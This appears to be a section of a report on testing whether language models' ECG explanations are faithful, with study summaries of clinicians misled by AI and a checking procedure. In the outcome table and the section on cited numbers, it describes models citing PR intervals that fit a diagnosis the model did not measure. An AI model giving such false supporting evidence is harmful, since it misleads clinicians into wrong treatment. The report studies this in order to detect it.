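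No study published up to October 2026 appears to have changed the PR interval, or any other interval, in an ECG and tested whether a language model changed both its diagnosis and the value it cited.

### A worked test with the PR interval

The test could start with a synthetic ECG, because its true PR interval is known. The simulator in *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) records when the atria and ventricles activate and calculates PR measures from those times, so an experimenter wouldn't have to rely on software to find the start of a faint P wave.

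Suppose the simulated patient has a normal rhythm at 67 beats per minute, with an RR interval of 900 ms and a PR interval of 160 ms. The T wave ends 400 ms after the QRS complex begins, so the next P wave begins 340 ms after the T wave ends. Moving every P wave 80 ms earlier lengthens the PR interval to 240 ms without changing the shape of any wave, but it also shortens the gap between the T wave and the next P wave to 260 ms. At a fixed heart rate, moving the P wave always changes both intervals, so the test needs a version that changes one without the other.

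| Version | PR interval | RR interval | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 ms | 900 ms | Starting point |
| Long PR | 240 ms | 900 ms | Main edit |
| Sham | 160 ms | 900 ms | P waves cut out and put back in place, to detect traces of the editing |
| Lower T wave | 160 ms | 900 ms | T waves 10% lower, as an unrelated change |
| Long PR, same gap | 240 ms | 980 ms | Keeps the gap between T wave and P wave at 340 ms |

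The model receives each version in a new conversation, with the same prompt asking for a diagnosis and the measurements that support it. The model must classify the original as normal and report a PR interval of about 160 ms, or the recording is unsuitable as a starting point. If the sham edit or the lower T wave changes the diagnosis, the main result is hard to interpret.

The next table lists the main outcomes when the PR interval increases from 160 to 240 ms. The last row describes a model that already fails at 160 ms.

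| Diagnosis | Cited PR interval | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, then first-degree block | 160, then 240 ms | The diagnosis depends on the edit and the evidence is accurate, as in a faithful explanation |
| Normal, then first-degree block | 160, then 220 ms for any long interval | The diagnosis depends on the edit, but the number probably comes from the diagnosis |
| Normal, then first-degree block | 160 ms both times | The diagnosis depends on the edit, but the model doesn't measure the interval it cites |
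| Normal both times | 160, then 240 ms | The model measures the interval but doesn't use it for the diagnosis |
| Normal both times | 160 ms both times | The model doesn't detect the change |
| First-degree block both times | 220 ms both times | The diagnosis comes from something else, and the evidence is false in both versions |

The first outcome still has to be checked against the version with the same gap between the T wave and the P wave. If the model diagnoses first-degree block at an RR interval of 900 ms but not at 980 ms, it may be using that gap. A further test would vary the PR interval from 180 to 240 ms in steps of 10 ms. If the model applies the criterion, its diagnosis should change just above 200 ms, and the value it cites should rise with the true one. If it already diagnoses the block at 180 ms and cites 180 ms, the evidence is accurate but can't justify the diagnosis.

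The fifth outcome may result from the input rather than the model's reasoning, because 80 ms spans less than three pixels in an image 336 pixels wide. If the model accepts the ECG signal, the experimenter should run the test with that as well as the image. A rule-based program can serve as a positive control. Its output must change when the measured interval passes 200 ms, so if it doesn't, the edit has failed.

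The test needs more than one simulated patient, because a model may react to an odd detail of a single recording. Suppose 100 simulated patients differ in heart rate, wave shape and noise, and the diagnosis changes in 80 of them after the PR edit and in four after the sham edit. The PR edit then changes the diagnosis about 76 percentage points more often than the processing alone, and the 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

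Synthetic recordings may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the experimenter should try shortening the PR interval in recordings from real patients with first-degree block. This tests whether the diagnosis needs a long PR interval, whereas lengthening the interval in a normal recording tests only whether a long one is enough to trigger the diagnosis. A model could pass the lengthening test and fail the shortening test if it also relies on other signs in these patients' recordings, such as those of age or other heart disease.

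The same recordings can test whether the text affects the diagnosis. The experimenter adds a sentence to the prompt stating that the PR interval is 160 ms or 240 ms, and pairs each sentence with each recording. In the two mismatched pairs, the diagnosis can match either the sentence or the waveform. Restricting answers to "yes" or "no" would avoid the confusion that affected ECG-R1, and would show whether the model uses the supplied evidence or repeats its initial diagnosis.

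## Checking an explanation before acting on it

A clinician with a patient waiting can compare the explanation with the ECG trace and may catch a wrong diagnosis that way, even though they can't edit the PR interval and run the model again.

Uncaught mistakes can lead to harmful treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two rhythms. The diagnosis was false in 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the false diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

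Doctors often overrule the software. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, they changed about 30% of 159,630 automatic readings. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The rates don't show how many of the changes were correct.

### Experiments with ECG readers

A wrong automatic diagnosis can mislead a reader even when it comes without an explanation. *Automation bias in medicine* analysed 9,000 ECG readings by trainee specialists, a third of them made without an automatic diagnosis. Incorrect automatic diagnoses lowered the readers' accuracy, and trainees outside cardiology agreed with the software more often than those in cardiology.

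Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, tested whether written explanations help doctors diagnose ECGs. They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. Twenty-one of the participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other 23 saw the AI's from the start. Both groups then saw the explanation and could change their answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

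| Readers | Unaided | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, own diagnosis first | 45 | 63 | 67 |
| Experts, own diagnosis first | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Novices, AI diagnosis first | – | 83 | 82 |
| Experts, AI diagnosis first | – | 82 | 82 |

The explanations changed accuracy by at most four points, and their overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). With an explanation, readers in the first group who had been wrong were more likely to accept a correct AI diagnosis, but those who had been right were also more likely to switch to a wrong one. Because the explanation always came last, some of these changes may reflect another look at the case.

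Readers who saw the AI's diagnosis first did better than the AI alone, so they seem to have corrected some of its errors. This result is uncertain because Cabitza and colleagues report only 1,352 responses, while full participation would have produced 2,180 diagnoses. If readers dropped out partway, the results would give too much weight to the first five cases, in which both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

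In *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), the same readers also rated the quality of each explanation, and they rated wrong explanations only slightly lower than correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant (effect size 0.15, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation). Readers who rated the explanations highly tended to trust AI more at the end (correlation 0.71). How convincing an explanation seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

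An explanation can also direct attention to part of the trace. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave 23 physicians in Würzburg nine ECGs each: three plain, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis. Average accuracy was 56% on the plain ECGs, 66% with the markings and 80% with the written diagnosis. Only the 24.6-point gain from the written diagnosis was statistically significant (p = 0.009, a standardised effect of 0.99). The markings raised the share of viewing time physicians spent on the relevant segments from 31% to 50%, but did not clearly improve their diagnoses.

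All the markings and written diagnoses in this experiment were correct, so it can't show whether either helps physicians catch an error. It does show that physicians sometimes reject a correct diagnosis, because those given the written diagnosis scored below 100%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some couldn't find the supporting segments on the trace. If so, including the lead and measurement that supported the diagnosis might have persuaded them.

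### Experiments in other specialties

Cabitza and colleagues ran a second experiment with 12 radiologists and 240 knee scans. The AI was right 80% of the time and explained its diagnoses with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Among radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first, accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone was 84% for the less specialised and 85% for the more specialised. With heat maps added, it was 73% and 80%. The overall effect of the maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but they made radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

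In *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported a larger test, in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and the same predictions with heat maps lowered it by 9.1 points. The maps could have shown clinicians that the model was using irrelevant features, but the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant.

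Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI that gave no explanations. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, senior clinicians checked the system's evidence more actively than junior ones, so the clinicians who most need to check may be less likely to do so.

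Explanations from language models may carry a further risk, because fluent text can sound more certain than its evidence warrants. The review describes this risk as plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly.

### What this implies for cited numbers

A cited interval has an advantage over a heat map because a clinician can check it by measuring the trace. If a model wrongly diagnoses first-degree AV block but cites a PR interval of 180 ms, the clinician can spot the error at once. But if it cites a false value of 220 ms, the explanation supports the wrong diagnosis until someone measures the trace, and a clinician too busy to do so might have been safer with no explanation.

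No study published up to October 2026 appears to have compared clinicians' decisions with and without cited ECG measurements. Such an experiment would need to show correct and incorrect diagnoses under three conditions: alone, with a true measurement, and with a false measurement that fits the diagnosis. It should also count how often clinicians reject correct diagnoses. If explanations made clinicians reject correct and incorrect diagnoses equally often, clinicians would have become more suspicious but no better at finding errors.

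### Chatbots and ECG images

General-purpose chatbots need the most checking, because they can describe an ECG fluently and still miss common abnormalities. *Performance of Generalist Multimodal Large Language Models in 12-Lead ECG Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on ECG images from 70 cardiology ward patients. Two cardiologists supplied the reference answers. The table shows sensitivity, the share of patients with each abnormality in whom the chatbot reported it.

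| Abnormality | Sensitivity across the chatbots |
|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | 0–33% |
| Prolonged QTc | 0–45% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 22% or lower |
| ST changes suggesting ischaemia | under 25% |

Overall accuracy was much higher, at 68% to 78%, but a chatbot can score well on uncommon abnormalities by answering "no". The conference abstract doesn't say how many patients had each condition, so some of these percentages may be based on only a few patients. The group's later journal paper, *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, also uses 70 images and covers six of the same models, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

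Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026), in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, used a larger set and an easier question. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each of 1,488 ECG images was normal or abnormal. All three had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

When the images included a grid, GPT-5.2's answers gave almost no information about whether an ECG was abnormal, although the model looks better by sensitivity alone. It labelled 83% of the abnormal ECGs as abnormal, but only about half of the ECGs it labelled abnormal actually were. From those two figures, we can work out that it also labelled about 83% of the normal ECGs as abnormal.

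The images did contain enough information. Conventional image networks trained on about 11,900 other ECGs from the same collection reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. The chatbots had no such training and were prompted only for a label and a confidence score. Prompting them for measurements first might have produced different results.

Somewhat newer models still have trouble reading ECGs. *CardioBench*, published in July 2026, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and they averaged 17.25 out of 100 on ECG reading. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, averaged 62.55 across all 13 tasks. The benchmark itself may be flawed, because the models averaged 17.34% on its five-option ethics questions, where guessing would score 20%. It also doesn't report sensitivity for each abnormality, and no such figures appear to exist for the flagship models released since then.

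A finding of "no abnormality" from any of the chatbots tested so far does not give a clinician reason to stop reading the ECG. When a chatbot does name an abnormality, the clinician can at least check the evidence it cites.

### A checking procedure

Suppose a model gives this invented explanation for a patient who isn't taking an anticoagulant:

*Atrial fibrillation at 76 beats per minute. In lead II, the RR intervals range from 560 to 960 ms, and there are no P waves.*

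**A reader can compare the model's numbers with the ECG machine's measurements.** The printout gives a heart rate of 76, which matches the model's, and a PR interval of 168 ms. A PR interval requires P waves, so either the machine or the model is wrong. The printout alone isn't enough to tell which, because measuring software can report a PR interval even in atrial fibrillation, as FeatureDB did.

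In lead II, the lead named in the explanation, the clinician measures 12 RR intervals. Eight are 800 ms, or 20 mm at the standard paper speed. Two are 560 ms (14 mm), each followed by one of 960 ms (24 mm). The range in the explanation is accurate. However, every QRS complex has a P wave before it. Before the two early beats, the P wave partly overlaps the previous T wave.

This ECG does not meet the criterion for atrial fibrillation, which requires an irregular rhythm with no repeating pattern and no distinct P waves. The rhythm is regular apart from two early beats, and it has P waves. The reported RR range was correct but not enough to support the diagnosis, and the claim about P waves was false.

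**The clinician can check whether the explanation left out a condition that fits the trace.** Premature atrial beats, early beats that start in the atria outside the sinoatrial node, also make the rhythm irregular. They fit this trace, with an early P wave before each early QRS complex. The clinician can confirm this in V1, where P waves are often easy to see. For other diagnoses, the clinician can find similar-looking conditions in a textbook protocol like the one Jin and colleagues used for their training texts.

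Here the trace supports the PR interval the machine measured and contradicts the model's explanation, so the clinician should reject the explanation. This ECG gives no reason to start an anticoagulant, although a ten-second recording can't rule out atrial fibrillation at other times.

Other mismatches call for different responses:

| Mismatch | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The values differ by a few milliseconds, on the same side of the limit | Measurement error or a different convention | Accept the finding |
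| The values fall on opposite sides of the limit | Either measurement could be wrong | Measure several beats by hand, and call the result borderline if it stays close |
| The value is right but doesn't meet the criterion | Insufficient evidence | Look for other evidence before accepting the diagnosis |
| The cited finding isn't on the trace | Inaccurate evidence | Set the explanation aside and read the ECG from the beginning |
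| The machine and the model agree, but the trace contradicts both | A shared error, or a model that copied the printout | Go by the trace, and ask a colleague if it is unclear |

The ECG machine's automatic reading isn't a reliable check on the diagnosis either. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, a comparison covering 526 patients, more than a third of the automatic readings were wrong. Agreement between the machine and the model is also weak evidence if the image given to the model included the machine's printed reading. Covering that text before uploading the image makes the two readings more independent.

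Checking an explanation verifies only the findings it mentions. A model can describe first-degree AV block correctly and miss a heart attack on the same trace, so the clinician still has to read the rest of the ECG. The check also doesn't show that the model relied on the evidence, which would take the kind of experiment described in the previous section. No trial appears to have tested this procedure, so how much time it takes and how many errors it catches are unknown.

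### What regulators require

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act withholds this exemption from software intended to analyse a medical image or a signal from a signal acquisition system. Software intended to diagnose from an ECG therefore remains a device, even if it explains its reasoning clearly. The rule depends on intended use, so it may not cover a general chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even when people upload ECGs to the chatbot.

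The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on their output.

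These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's existing medical device rules apply in the meantime. Article 13 doesn't set a test for whether a cited PR interval is accurate or whether the diagnosis depended on it.
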